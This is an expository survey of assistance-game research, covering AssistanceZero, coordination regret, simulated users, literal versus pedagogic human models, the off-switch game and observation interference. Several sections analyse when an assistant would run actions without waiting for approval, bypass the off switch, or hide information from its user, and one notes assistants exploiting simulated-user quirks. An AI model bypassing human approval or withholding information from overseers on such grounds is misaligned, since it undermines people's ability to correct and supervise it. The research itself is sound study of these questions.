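The reward maximizer builds much faster than people do and predicts them badly. The imitator predicts individual actions well, but its small errors accumulate. The piKL model searches for rewarding actions while staying close to the imitator, and it matches people best overall. Assistants trained with piKL models also worked best with the other simulated humans, so Laidlaw and colleagues used a piKL model for the main experiments.

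They write that some optimal human strategy depends only on the state and θ, and cite the original CIRL paper. But that paper's result also lets the human's strategy depend on the robot's belief, and in the game with four drinks it has to. In practice, they found that a model with memory predicted people better than one given only the current state.

The human model reacts to the assistant within a session because its input includes the blocks the assistant has placed. It was also learned partly from people who knew they had a helper. But its strategy doesn't change as the assistant learns. AssistanceZero therefore approximates one robot update of iterated best response, starting from a human strategy estimated from data. It never computes the human's best response to the finished assistant, so nobody knows whether the pair is close to an equilibrium. Another round would require retraining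 the human model against the assistant or recording people who had become used to it.

### Results with people

Laidlaw and colleagues compared their assistant with one trained to imitate the experienced helper. Sixteen participants then built a house five times each. After a practice build, they built once alone, once with each assistant and once with a human expert, in varying order. They rated the helpers from 1 to 5.

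| Helper | Simulated human's building actions | Share built by helper | Average rating by participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | | |
| Imitation of a human helper | 241 | 3% | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% | 3.1 |
| Human expert | | | 4.0 |

Participants needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than when building alone. They were especially impressed by how it learned from corrections. Once, when it had built the walls too high, the person broke one of the extra blocks and it removed the rest. An assistant can learn to do this without an equilibrium, because people rarely break blocks that belong in the house and most houses have walls with level tops.

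The study is good evidence that a best response to a data-based model can help real people with a complicated task. The comparison with imitation is weaker evidence because the imitator was trained on only nine sessions with a human helper, although it was first pretrained to predict the builder in 10,000 simulated sessions. Each participant also used AssistanceZero for only one house, so the study can't show whether people would change how they build once they knew what it could do.

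### From blocks to conversation

Laidlaw and colleagues proposed extending the method to chatbots. Messages would be the actions, a written description of the user's task would be θ, and a language model would play the user. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) develops a similar game and an assistant for it called REVOIR. Either the user or the assistant can end the conversation, so the assistant has to decide whether another question is worthwhile.

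The value of a question is how much the answer is expected to improve what the assistant does next. The thermostat in the earlier example would lose 2.4 points on average by choosing 18 degrees without asking. If its owner answers truthfully, asking avoids that entire loss, so the thermostat should ask whenever the question's burden on her is less than 2.4 points.

REVOIR also fixes a model of the user and solves the resulting POMDP, so it computes a best response rather than an equilibrium. In its tests, a language model plays the user, but the assistant plans with a different model of how users behave. The assistant therefore can't succeed merely by knowing exactly how its test partner chooses each reply.

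## Learning to coordinate by repeated play

The methods described so far compute at least one player's strategy before the human and the robot interact. If the two will interact thousands of times, they could instead develop a code during those interactions.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study this possibility in an online version of the one-round game. The players repeat the round T times, and θ may change from round to round. The sequence of θs can follow any pattern, with no prior assumed, but it is fixed before play begins, so it can't depend on what the players do. After each round, both players see the reward, which lies between 0 and 1.

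The human learns more from each round than the robot does. She knows θ and the reward function, so she can work out what any other reply would have earned. The robot sees only the reward it obtained. If there are ten possible drinks and it earns 0 for pouring tea, it knows that tea was wrong but not which drink was right.

### Assistance regret

*Assistance regret* compares what the players earned with what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned over the same rounds:

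R = α · max over (πᴴ, πᴿ) of Σ r(πᴴ, πᴿ; θₜ) − Σ r(πᴴₜ, πᴿₜ; θₜ)

Both sums run over the T rounds, and πᴴₜ and πᴿₜ are the strategies the players used in round t. The best pair can stay fixed even if she wants something different every day, because her strategy includes an action for every θ.

α is the fraction of the optimum that the players try to match. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues set it to 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, the most an efficient algorithm can guarantee in every game. If the best pair would have earned 1,000 points and the players earned 600, their regret is 632 − 600 = 32. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average shortfall per round shrinks toward zero. Even then, the players could still get the right drink only about 63 times in 100 in a game where a perfect code would always work.

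### A slow learner and a fast one

In the tea and coffee game, players who updated at the same time swapped codes forever. The same happens to players who learn from experience if they start with different codes and both switch after every wrong drink.

Suppose she reconsiders her code only every 20 rounds, while the robot still switches after every wrong drink. The first drink is wrong, the robot switches, and the next 19 are right. When she reconsiders, she has no reason to change. Even if she changed her code every 20 rounds, only one drink in 20 would be wrong.

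A slow robot and a fast human would do equally well in this game. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues make the human the slow one, and she is better placed to choose the code because she can evaluate codes that nobody has tried. Before each round she runs a planning program on all the past θs. The program returns a complete pair of strategies, and she plays her half without regard to what the robot has been doing. The robot has to discover the other half. Their regret is then the sum of two parts:

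- the planning loss, which is how far the planned pairs fall short of α times the best fixed pair;
- the coordination loss, which is how much less the players earn than the planned pairs would have earned, because the robot has not caught up.

The coordination loss depends on how often the plan changes, so the planning program must change it rarely. The program divides the robot's replies into fractions and then draws whole replies at random, as in the earlier single-round method. Fresh draws in every round would change the plan even if the fractions stayed the same, so the program draws its random numbers once and reuses them. It also finds the fractions with an optimization method that usually keeps its previous answer. The number of changes grows only about as fast as √T.

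### One learner for each human action

The robot runs a separate learning program for each action the human might take. With ten actions for each player, the robot has 10¹⁰ strategies but needs only ten learners, each choosing among ten replies. A round goes as follows:

1. The robot sees the human's action and turns to the learner for that action.
2. The learner picks a reply at random, favoring replies with larger weights.
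3. It sees the reward and adjusts its weights. The other learners stay as they were.
4. It takes a small share of the total weight and spreads it equally over all the replies.

The last step lets the robot adapt quickly. Suppose left has meant tea for 10,000 rounds and now means coffee. A learner that chooses by total past reward would need about 10,000 more rounds before coffee overtook tea, even if it could see what both drinks would have earned. A learner that keeps giving every reply a little weight recovers much sooner. Because the learners are separate, the robot has to discover the change separately for left and for right.

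The robot needs only a list of its own actions and the rewards it receives, not a model of the human or the game. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that any learner with an equally good guarantee would also work. If the plan changes S times, the robot's loss from catching up grows about as √(T·S). Since S is about √T, this is √(T·√T) = T^(3/4). The planning loss grows only as √T, so total regret against 63 percent of the optimum grows about as T^(3/4). Halving the average shortfall per round therefore takes 16 times as many rounds.

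This guarantee is informative only after many rounds. Regret can never exceed T, the number of rounds, and with ten actions per player the bound is larger than T until about 100 million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms. The players may learn much faster than the bound guarantees, and Ananthakrishnan and colleagues note that its dependence on the number of actions may be loose.

### Agreeing on a code beforehand

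If the players can agree on a code before the first round, regret over T rounds grows only about as √T, so four times as many rounds are enough to halve the average shortfall. They agree on a random string of human actions that serves as an alarm, and on a table that assigns each robot strategy its own sequence of human actions. Whenever the plan changes, the human plays the alarm and then the sequence for the robot's new strategy. The robot looks up the strategy and follows it exactly until the next alarm.

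If the human and the robot each have ten actions and play a million rounds, the alarm is 12 actions long and the sequence is 10, so each change of plan takes at most 22 rounds. The chance that the human ever plays the alarm by accident is at most one in a million. The robot no longer has to experiment or even see its rewards.

This requires the players to agree on a lot in advance, but the original problem was that they had no prior agreement. It is an open question whether √T is possible without such agreement.

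Ananthakrishnan and colleagues call √T regret optimal up to logarithmic factors. Their argument uses a game in which the human has one action and the robot guesses the toss of a slightly biased coin. If the bias is about 1/√T, T tosses are too few to identify the favored side reliably, and the expected loss is about √T. But this loss is regret against the full optimum. A robot that guesses at random has no regret against 63 percent of the optimum, because it earns 0.5 points per round on average and that benchmark is only about 0.32.

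### When the guarantee fails

The guarantee requires that her preferences do not react to play. Suppose she may want tea, coffee or juice but has only two signals, and an opponent who knows how both players learn chooses which drink she wants in each round. The players may randomize, but only independently of each other. To get tea right more than half the time, the robot must pour tea more than half the time after one of the signals. To get coffee right that often, it must pour coffee more than half the time after the other signal. It then pours juice less than half the time after either signal. So there is always a drink they would get right at most half the time, and the opponent can make her want it.

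The least frequent of the three drinks came up in at most a third of the rounds, so a fixed code for the other two, chosen in hindsight, would have earned at least 2/3 of a point per round. The players earn at most 1/2, so they fall short of that code by at least 1/6 of a point per round, however long they play. If they are compared with only 63 percent of the optimum, the same argument works only with five or more possible preferences. Real preferences usually react more mildly, as when someone tires of tea after drinking it all week. The theorem shows that no guarantee can cover every case, but it does not show that learning fails in these milder ones.

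The human's part is also unrealistic. If she and the robot each had ten actions, she would have to track 100 fractions, update them by a difficult calculation after every round, and know the reward for every combination of actions. The robot's part is easier to use with real people. Its guarantee doesn't depend on how she chose her code, so if she changes it only a few times, the robot will eventually do nearly as well as if it had known each code.

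Radanovic, Devidze and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Collaborate in Markov Decision Processes*, obtained a related result for a partner who adapts in an unknown way. The robot knows the reward function, and each player sees the other's strategy after every episode. If the partner's strategy changes by at most about T^(−s) between episodes, where T is the number of episodes, the robot's regret grows as T^(1 − 3s/7) or T^(1/4), whichever is larger. At s = 1, regret grows as T^(4/7). At s = 0, the partner may change abruptly, and no efficient algorithm can keep regret growing more slowly than T if learning parity with noise, a standard problem in computer science, is as hard as researchers believe.

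This supports pairing a slow partner with an adaptive robot, but Radanovic and colleagues also note that a person may respond badly to a robot that changes abruptly. They therefore designed a second algorithm that adapts the robot's strategy gradually, with a regret guarantee of the same order.

Without a code agreed beforehand, the robot must also see the reward, but the original definition of an assistance game rules this out. The robot might get a rating after each drink, but often nobody will give one. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) describes a harder problem in which only the human sees the reward, and she is still learning what she likes. She chooses one of several levers, the robot decides which lever to pull, and she sees the payoff. The robot has to infer from her choices what she has learned so far.

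### Training with a simulated human

A designer can avoid the problem of unseen rewards by letting the robot practice on a simulated human whose θ is available to the training program. In *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019) trained a simulated human and an assistant together, both as neural networks. The two moved around a grid of 25 squares containing ten objects of two kinds, and only the simulated human was told which kind to collect. The pair gained 1 point for each correct object and lost 1 for each wrong one. The assistant received no reward information until the end of each ten-step game, so it had to infer the goal from the human's behavior.

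The table gives average scores on new games. In the second column, the pair paid 0.4 points each time the simulated human moved.

| | Moving is free | Moving costs 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated human alone | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| With trained assistant | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| With assistant that was told the goal | 4.9 | 4.0 |

When moving carried a penalty, the assistant learned to draw conclusions even from the human standing still, and it collected most of the objects. In another version, the players could see only neighboring squares, and the assistant sometimes knew the goal already. When it didn't, the players learned an exchange that nobody had programmed. The assistant moved to where the human could see it, which worked as a question, and the human answered by stepping toward the object only if it was worth collecting.

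Training both networks at once was unstable when the players saw images instead of simple descriptions of the grid. With a separate learner for each player, 75 percent of runs failed. Woodward and colleagues attribute the instability partly to each learner not seeing the other's actions and partly to changes in the other's behavior. After they modified the networks to address the first cause, 64 percent of runs still failed.

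Ten people then played 20 games with a trained assistant and 20 without. They averaged 4.2 points with it and 3.8 alone, while the assistants averaged 4.6 with their training partners. In 12 percent of the games with people, the assistant inferred the wrong goal and collected only the wrong objects. Excluding those games, the average with people was 4.7, about the same as for the trained pairs. The assistants could work well enough with people, but they had learned to infer goals from partners who signaled somewhat differently.

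### Whether the conventions carry over

The simulated pairs also formed habits that had nothing to do with the task. In one experiment, a pair always made its first move in the same direction, but the direction differed between training runs. Woodward and colleagues suggested training each assistant with a population of partners.

The philosopher David Lewis described a convention as a self-sustaining pattern of behavior that settles a coordination problem with several possible solutions. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents* (2026) uses the term for the habits that programs acquire through self-play, and names Hanabi as the game that exposed the drawbacks of these habits.

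Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, tested the population approach. They trained many programs by self-play in a wide variety of layouts and kept copies from early, middle and late in training. Then they froze these programs and trained a new one to cooperate with all of them. A frozen partner is the extreme case of a slow learner, since it never changes.

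In a task where two players had to reach the same goal, self-play in varied layouts prepared programs for new layouts but not for new partners. When both the layout and the partner were new, these programs scored about half as much as the one trained with the population. Varying the layouts alone had not stopped the programs from learning arbitrary conventions.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a study with 73 people in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. The participants scored higher with the population-trained program than with programs trained by five other methods, and rated it as more adaptable and less frustrating. This is good evidence that training with varied partners helps a program work with strangers. It is less informative about assistance games, because both players in Overcooked know what to cook.

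*Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) trains programs to notice what their partner is attending to and to settle on a shared choice during the game. Unfamiliar partners can then coordinate without having learned the same convention beforehand.

Newer work on assistants often replaces the jointly trained human with a model learned from data. Laidlaw and colleagues cite Woodward's simulated human as an example of a model that can differ greatly from real people. For language model assistants, *MIMESIS* (2026) first trains a simulated user to show 13 realistic kinds of behavior, then freezes it while the assistant learns. Across eight test environments, assistants trained this way outperformed those trained with an off-the-shelf language model as the user, and they did so with each of the nine simulated users not used in training.

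*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) warns that even when the simulated user is frozen, an assistant may learn to exploit its quirks without giving better answers. In the paper's tests, an assistant trained with a fine-tuned user model scored highest with every simulated user, including those not used in its training. An assistant trained with a different simulator did worse the longer it talked to the fine-tuned one, because its training had not included that kind of follow-up message.

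## When people do not play the computed strategy

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask whether it is safer for a designer to mistakenly build a pragmatic robot for users who don't teach or a literal robot for users who do.

In one example, a robot has to learn whether walking on the grass is allowed, and it sees a person take the pavement. If grass is allowed, a literal human takes the pavement half the time, while a pedagogic human always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. If the two possibilities are equally likely beforehand, a literal robot that sees her on the pavement concludes that the grass is forbidden with probability 2/3, while a pragmatic robot is certain of it. A robot therefore infers too much when it is pragmatic and the human is literal, and too little in the reverse case.

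### A ranking that holds in every shared-reward game

Write J(human, robot) for the expected reward of a pair. Milli and Dragan prove that

J(pedagogic, pragmatic) ≥ J(pedagogic, literal) ≥ J(literal, literal) ≥ J(literal, pragmatic)

Each inequality follows from how one of the players came about:

1. The pragmatic robot is a best response to the pedagogic human, so no other robot does better with her.
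2. The pedagogic human does at least as well against the literal robot as the literal human does.
3. The literal robot is a best response to the literal human.

The proof requires an exact best response only from the robot. It still holds under many kinds of human error, as long as the human does no worse than she did before.

A literal robot paired with a pedagogic human therefore earns at least as much as a pragmatic robot paired with a literal human. The literal robot also has the better worst case, because the lowest of the four values is always one of the pragmatic robot's. Milli and Dragan conclude that the literal assumption is more robust.

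### Demonstrations from sixty people

Milli and Dragan tested the ranking on data from a 2016 experiment by Mark Ho and colleagues, who recruited 60 people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each participant moved around a grid toward a goal worth 10 points. The grid's tiles came in three colors, and each color was either safe or carried a penalty of 2 points per step, which made eight possible reward functions. Participants knew which colors were dangerous and earned two cents per point.

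One group earned points only for their own moves. The other group heard that a learner would watch their demonstration and then act in a different grid, and that the learner's points would count toward their bonus. The second group more often visited several safe colors and walked in loops over safe tiles.

The model of the literal human is a softmax response to the points. The pedagogic human also values what the literal robot learns from each step:

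r′ = r + κ · (literal robot's belief in the true θ after the step − its belief before)

Here κ sets how much she cares about teaching. The parameters came from later work by Ho and colleagues, who had chosen them as the best qualitative match to the demonstrations. Each robot started by treating the eight reward functions as equally likely, watched a demonstration and guessed the most probable one. Its score was how often it guessed correctly.

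When Milli and Dragan generated the demonstrations from the models, the pragmatic robot did best with the pedagogic human, as the theory predicts. With real demonstrations, the literal robot was more accurate with both groups. The pragmatic robot with the literal group did significantly worse than the literal robot with the teaching group, which agrees with the ranking. But within the teaching group, the literal robot's lead over the pragmatic one was not statistically significant, so the data don't establish that a literal robot is better for people who teach. Still, modeling the teaching brought no measurable benefit, even with a well-regarded model tuned to these demonstrations.

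One possible reason is that people who are asked to teach don't always do so. The literal model better described 89.7 percent of the people in the literal group, but the pedagogic model better described only 70.0 percent of those in the teaching group. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population in which 70 percent taught and the rest acted literally, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90 percent, while the literal robot's accuracy hardly changed.

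In another model, each person follows the pedagogic strategy with probability α at every step and the literal one otherwise. The best single value for the teaching group was α = 0.5, and the pragmatic robot was right 97 percent of the time with people simulated at that value. When each participant was given a separate α, the robot's accuracy fell back to 90 percent because the participants differed widely.

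This drop is too small to explain the result, because the pragmatic robot would have beaten the literal one even at 90 percent. People must have departed from the model in other ways that nobody has identified. Giving the pragmatic robot the mixed model, which predicted people much better, didn't improve its guesses.

The experiment covers one kind of task. Participants believed they were teaching another person, and the learner did nothing during the demonstrations, so participants could not notice and correct a misunderstanding.

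### The same test in the block task

The block task illustrates what the ranking does not settle. Suppose the prior probability of the wide shape is 0.1. The payoffs come from Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, but the expected rewards in the last column are new calculations.

| Human | Robot | Reward if she wants wide | Reward if she wants tall | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | Literal | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |
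| Literal | Pragmatic | 2 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Pedagogic | Literal | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |
| Pedagogic | Pragmatic | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |

As before, the literal robot always completes the tall shape at this prior, and the pragmatic robot always plays side. A literal human who wants the tall shape starts at the side half the time, and the pragmatic robot then completes the wide shape. That mistake accounts for the whole drop from 2.0 to 1.1.

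At a prior of 0.5, the literal robot also plays side whatever it sees, so the two robots behave identically. The designer's assumption about the human therefore doesn't affect J, which is 1.5 if she is literal and 2 if she is pedagogic.

The four values at 0.1 follow the ranking and seem to support choosing the literal robot. J falls from 1.8 to 1.1 when the robot wrongly assumes that people teach, but only from 2.0 to 1.8 when it wrongly assumes that they don't.

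At a prior of 0.3, however, the literal robot earns 1.4 with either human, while the pragmatic robot earns 1.3 with a literal human and 2.0 with a pedagogic one. The ranking still holds, but now a robot that wrongly assumes people teach loses 0.1, and one that wrongly assumes they don't loses 0.6. The two losses are equal at a prior of 0.2. The theorem ranks the four pairs but doesn't compare the gaps between them, so a designer can't use it to determine which mistake loses more.

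The choice between the literal and pragmatic robots also depends on how many people teach. At a prior of 0.1, the pragmatic robot earns more on average only if over 78 percent of users teach. At 0.3, just over 14 percent is enough. If 70 percent of users taught, as the better-fitting models suggest for Ho's teaching group, the literal robot would be the better choice at 0.1 and the pragmatic robot at 0.3.

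### Whether she can get what she wants

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac respond to Milli and Dragan by arguing that a pragmatic robot responds more to what the person does, which gives her more control over the outcome whether or not the robot's model of her is accurate.

The table supports part of this. The literal robot never completes the wide shape at a prior of 0.1. With the pragmatic robot, a side block always leads to the wide shape and a top block to the tall one, so the human can get either shape. Even the literal human, who scores 1.1 on average, has this control, but she loses points because she doesn't use it.

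Control and reward are different measures, though, and the table gives no reason to think a literal human would prefer control. Nine in ten people want the tall shape, and the pragmatic robot would spoil it for half of them. The argument for the pragmatic robot is stronger if people use it repeatedly. Someone who ends up with the wrong shape can learn to start on top next time, and J would climb from 1.1 toward 2.0. With the literal robot, someone who wants the wide shape can't learn anything that would help. Neither pair of researchers tested whether people learn this.

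The advantage also disappears at a prior of 0.5, where the robots are the same. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that a pragmatic robot lets the human reach every goal, but their proof covers only action-separable games.

Milli and Dragan suggest that if simpler robots are easier to teach, a designer may gain more by helping people become pedagogic than by making the robot reason more deeply.

### The off-switch game

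Whether the robot lets the human overrule it can also depend on the human model. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that is considering an action and has three options. It can take the action immediately, without consulting the human. It can tell her the plan and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off. The action is worth U to her, and an inactive robot is worth 0. She knows U, but the robot has only a belief about it.

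If π(U) is the probability that she allows an action worth U, the robot's incentive to wait is

Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max(E[U], 0)

The first term is the value of waiting, and the second is the value of the better alternative, acting or shutting down. A rational human allows the action exactly when U is not negative, so waiting is never worse than either alternative. It is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be positive or negative, however confident it is that the action is good.

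If the robot instead treats her choice as random and independent of U, waiting is never better than choosing for itself. A noisy human falls between these cases. Suppose an assistant is deciding whether to cancel its owner's meeting. Canceling is worth 2 if she no longer needs the meeting and −2 if she does. The table gives the expected reward for different levels of confidence that canceling is right. β has the same meaning as before, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the letter for the amount of noise, so a higher β in their paper means more noise rather than less.

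| Robot's confidence | Cancel at once | Wait, rational human | Wait, β = 1 | Wait, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.20 | 0.96 | 0.66 |
| 0.80 | 1.20 | 1.60 | 1.36 | 1.06 |
| 0.95 | 1.80 | 1.90 | 1.66 | 1.36 |
| 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.76 | 1.46 |

The human makes the right decision 88 percent of the time at β = 1 and 73 percent at β = 0.5. Gains and losses are equal in size here, so the robot should wait only if she is right more often than it would be by deciding itself. A robot that is certain waits only for a human who never errs, and even then it gains nothing by waiting.

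For a robot whose belief is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(override)

Here π′(U) is how quickly the human's chance of allowing the action rises with the action's value U, and an override is any decision that differs from the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because her overrides depend on U, and this gain grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if her overrides were random.

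Bypassing the human is sometimes sensible. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. But a robot with a mistaken model of an adult would reason in the same way.

Making the robot as uncertain as possible does not solve the problem either. In simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched what the evidence justified, and extra uncertainty reduced its value more sharply when it had more actions to choose from.

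The results also depend on how researchers represent human error. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) recasts the problem so that chance sets the rules before play begins. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) object that the irrational human in that paper unrealistically minimizes her own utility. In their version, the robot learns her utility from choices she reports. They prove that the robot always stays under supervision if she is fully rational. If her rationality is limited, it does so only if it models its uncertainty about what she wants.

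In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), Benavoli and colleagues also find that a person's choices can be mistaken for errors when she can't compare her options. She may choose one today and the other tomorrow, and a robot that takes her for irrational has less reason to defer to her. They conclude that the robot's model should allow for preferences that leave some options unranked. Their example assumes that both players know the same prior, which they say is unlikely in real applications.

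### A rational human who sees less

Even perfect rationality doesn't guarantee deference if the robot knows something the human doesn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues, in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, describe an assistant that writes code to delete files. The user knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the assistant knows whether the code is of the legacy or the modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code earns:

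| Her system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human can't tell whether she is approving legacy or modern code. Her best response is to allow the code to run on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, which earns 1 point on average. The optimal assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. She follows the same rule, and the average rises to 1.75. The assistant bypasses her on legacy code because a wrong decision there loses little, and she would refuse to run it in the case where running it helps.

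In an optimal pair, she can also infer from the waiting that the code is modern, but her best rule is the same if she doesn't.

Giving the human more information may make the assistant defer to her even less. In a variant with three system versions, the optimal assistant always waits for the human's decision when she sees only the first digit of the version number. When she sees the whole number, the assistant waits for her decision on one type of code and runs the other at once, and the average reward rises from 1 to 1.33. Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always wait without lowering the average reward if its observations add nothing to hers, or if it can tell her everything it has seen.

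All these strategies maximize the shared reward, so the user is better off by that measure. Garber and colleagues warn that the reward function may leave out some of what she cares about, and that if it does, a robot that avoids the switch is more worrying than one would judge from the reward alone.

### Why a helpful robot might hide information

In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) ask when a robot that shares the human's goal would restrict what she sees. They define an action as interfering if another action would have the same effect on the world and the reward but give her more information.

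One reason for an assistant to interfere with what a human sees is to find out her preferences. Suppose she has to choose between two ordinary computers for a job, and they differ only in the make of the processor, which she hardly cares about. The assistant will later choose between an ordinary machine and one with graphics chips, a difference she cares about a great deal. If she picks the machine she likes better, the assistant learns nothing useful for that later choice. It can learn more by disguising one of the two as a graphics machine and watching which she picks.

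This incentive disappears if she plays optimally. She can then use her unimportant choice as a code, taking the first machine if she prefers graphics chips and the second if she doesn't, and the assistant has no need to mislead her. Emmons and colleagues consider such a code implausible for a real person, because she and the assistant would have to agree on it first. Telling the assistant her preferences would solve the problem more simply.

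Optimal play by the user removes some of the assistant's reasons to interfere with what she sees, but not all of them. If the assistant knows which versions of a program are compatible with her system but can't tell her, the best it can do is hide the incompatible versions from the list. Letting it send her messages removes that reason too.

A softmax human creates a different incentive. For example, a person might have to choose between two settings for a command, one worth 0 and the other equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. She can learn which setting is better and by how much from a full manual page. A short summary shows only which one is better, so she expects that setting to be worth 4.

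| β | Expected reward with summary | Expected reward with full page |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.52 | 3.71 |
| 1 | 3.93 | 3.86 |
| 3 | 4.00 | 3.98 |
| perfectly rational | 4.00 | 4.00 |

Under the softmax formula, she errs more often when less is at stake, so she makes more mistakes if she reads that the difference is 1 than if she believes it is 4. Above a β of about 0.77, the assistant does better by withholding the full page. Below that, she makes so many mistakes that the assistant does better by telling her when 7 points are at stake. Emmons and colleagues prove that for every finite β, some game gives the assistant a reason to interfere even though neither player has private information.

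The stated motivation for the example is that a long page is easier to misread, but the calculation doesn't include this effect. The assistant hides the page only because of how the formula links errors to stakes. If real people make as many mistakes with small stakes as with large ones, the assistant has no reason to hide it.

### Testing a strategy before people use it

A designer can test a human model on people whose behavior was not used to fit it. This requires knowing those people's preferences, so the designer should assign them, as Ho and colleagues did with the tile colors. The designer should also split the data by person, because participants in the same experiment differed so much that a model could predict new actions by people in the fitting data and still fail on people outside it.

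Milli and Dragan prove that predicting a person's actions well is not enough to infer what she wants. Their proof uses nine observations, which could describe a person who wants tea three times and coffee six times. When she wants tea, she reaches left twice and waits once. When she wants coffee, she waits twice and reaches right four times. Model A has exactly these frequencies. Model B differs only when she wants coffee, in which case she waits 2/3 of the time and reaches right 1/3 of the time.

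Model A predicts her actions better, but model B can give the robot more accurate beliefs about her preferences. Suppose the robot gives tea and coffee equal prior probability. When she waits, its belief in coffee stays at 1/2 under model A and rises to 2/3 under model B. She wanted coffee in two of the three cases where she waited, so the robot gives the true preferences in all nine cases a joint probability of 0.125 with model A and 0.148 with model B. Model B does better here because its error happens to compensate for the error in the prior.

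The designer should feed the held-out actions to each candidate robot and score both the probability it assigns to the true θ and the reward it earns by acting on its belief. Recordings are enough when the person finishes before the robot starts. If she would react to the robot's actions, only a live trial can show how. Laidlaw and colleagues evaluated AssistanceZero with both recordings and live trials.

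The next test is to score each strategy against several types of human. Emmons and colleagues did this in a simulated shop with five products. Each product's value is the sum of two random numbers between 0 and 1. The human sees the first number for every product, and the assistant sees the second for two of them. The assistant may hide products before she chooses, and it hides those that look worst to it. They varied her β from 0.01 to 100. The averages at the two extremes are simple enough to calculate exactly:

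| Products hidden | Human who picks at random | Human who picks the best she sees |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.35 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 1.13 | 1.29 |
| 4 | 1.21 | 1.21 |

A designer who was sure the user was careful would hide one product, while one who expected random choices would hide four, which makes the decision for the user. Hiding four also has the best worst case. But hiding three is at most 0.09 worse than the best strategy for either type, while hiding four is 0.14 worse with the careful user. For an assistance game, the list of types should include a literal human, a pedagogic one, a mixture of the two and several levels of noise.

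Average reward can hide a loss of control, so another useful check is the most that any human strategy could earn against the robot for each θ. In the block task with a prior of 0.1, the literal robot fails this check because the maximum for the wide shape is 0.

Finally, the designer should vary β and record where the robot stops waiting for approval or starts hiding information. The assistant that is 95 percent sure about the meeting stops waiting when β falls below about 1.47. If held-out data put β at 1.5, give or take 0.3, the estimate is too imprecise to determine whether that assistant should wait for approval.

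## When the human and the robot want different things

When a sales robot works for the shop and the customers know it, a designer can still compute the two sides' best responses in turn. But the earlier proof that this loop stops relied on the shared reward J, which no exact update could lower. With separate payoffs, a player's update raises that player's own payoff and may lower the other's by just as much. No single quantity has to rise with every update, so the loop can return to a pair of strategies it has already visited.

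### A buyer who hides what she wants

Suppose a customer of an online shop wants either a lamp or a rug, with equal probability. She clicks on one of them to read its description. The seller's robot sees the click and adds a dollar to the price of one of the two items. She then buys the item she wants and pays the extra dollar if the robot picked that item.

The loop starts with a customer who clicks on what she wants and a robot that responds to this as well as it can:

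| Who has just changed | She clicks on | The robot raises the price of | She pays the extra dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | the item she wants | the item she clicked | always |
| Human | the other item | the item she clicked | never |
| Robot | the other item | the item she didn't click | always |
| Human | the item she wants | the item she didn't click | never |
| Robot | the item she wants | the item she clicked | always |

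The last pair is the same as the first, so the loop runs through these four pairs forever. Each change earns the player who makes it one more dollar, so there are no ties, and no tie-breaking rule can stop the cycle. The cycle also proves that this game has no potential, which would be a number that depends only on the strategies and rises with every improving move. That number would have to be higher after four moves than at the start, even though the strategies are the same.

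In every equilibrium, her clicks carry no information about what she wants, and the robot ignores them. If clicks on the lamp came more often from people who wanted the lamp, the robot would raise the lamp's price after such a click, and those people would do better to click on the rug. In one equilibrium, she tosses a coin to decide where to click and the robot always raises the price of the lamp, so she pays the extra dollar half the time.

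The game closely resembles matching pennies. *Nash equilibria in human sensorimotor interactions explained by Q-learning with intrinsic costs* describes matching pennies as a two-choice version of rock-paper-scissors. In the equilibrium of matching pennies, each player chooses either option with equal probability.

The loop never settles on such an equilibrium, but over a full cycle each player uses each of two strategies half the time, and those averages form an equilibrium. A designer can use this by computing each player's best response to the average of the other's past play. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the averages produced this way approach an equilibrium in every finite two-player game where one player's gain is the other's loss.

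### Goals that partly overlap

The players' interests often conflict only in part. Suppose a robot controls the heating in an office. The building's owner wants it to supply an amount of heat θ, between 0 and 1, that depends on how cold the worker in the office feels. Only the worker knows θ, and she would like a little more heat, θ + b. If the robot supplies y, its loss is (y − θ)² and hers is (y − θ − b)². All values of θ are equally likely, and the worker can send the robot one of two messages, "low" or "high".

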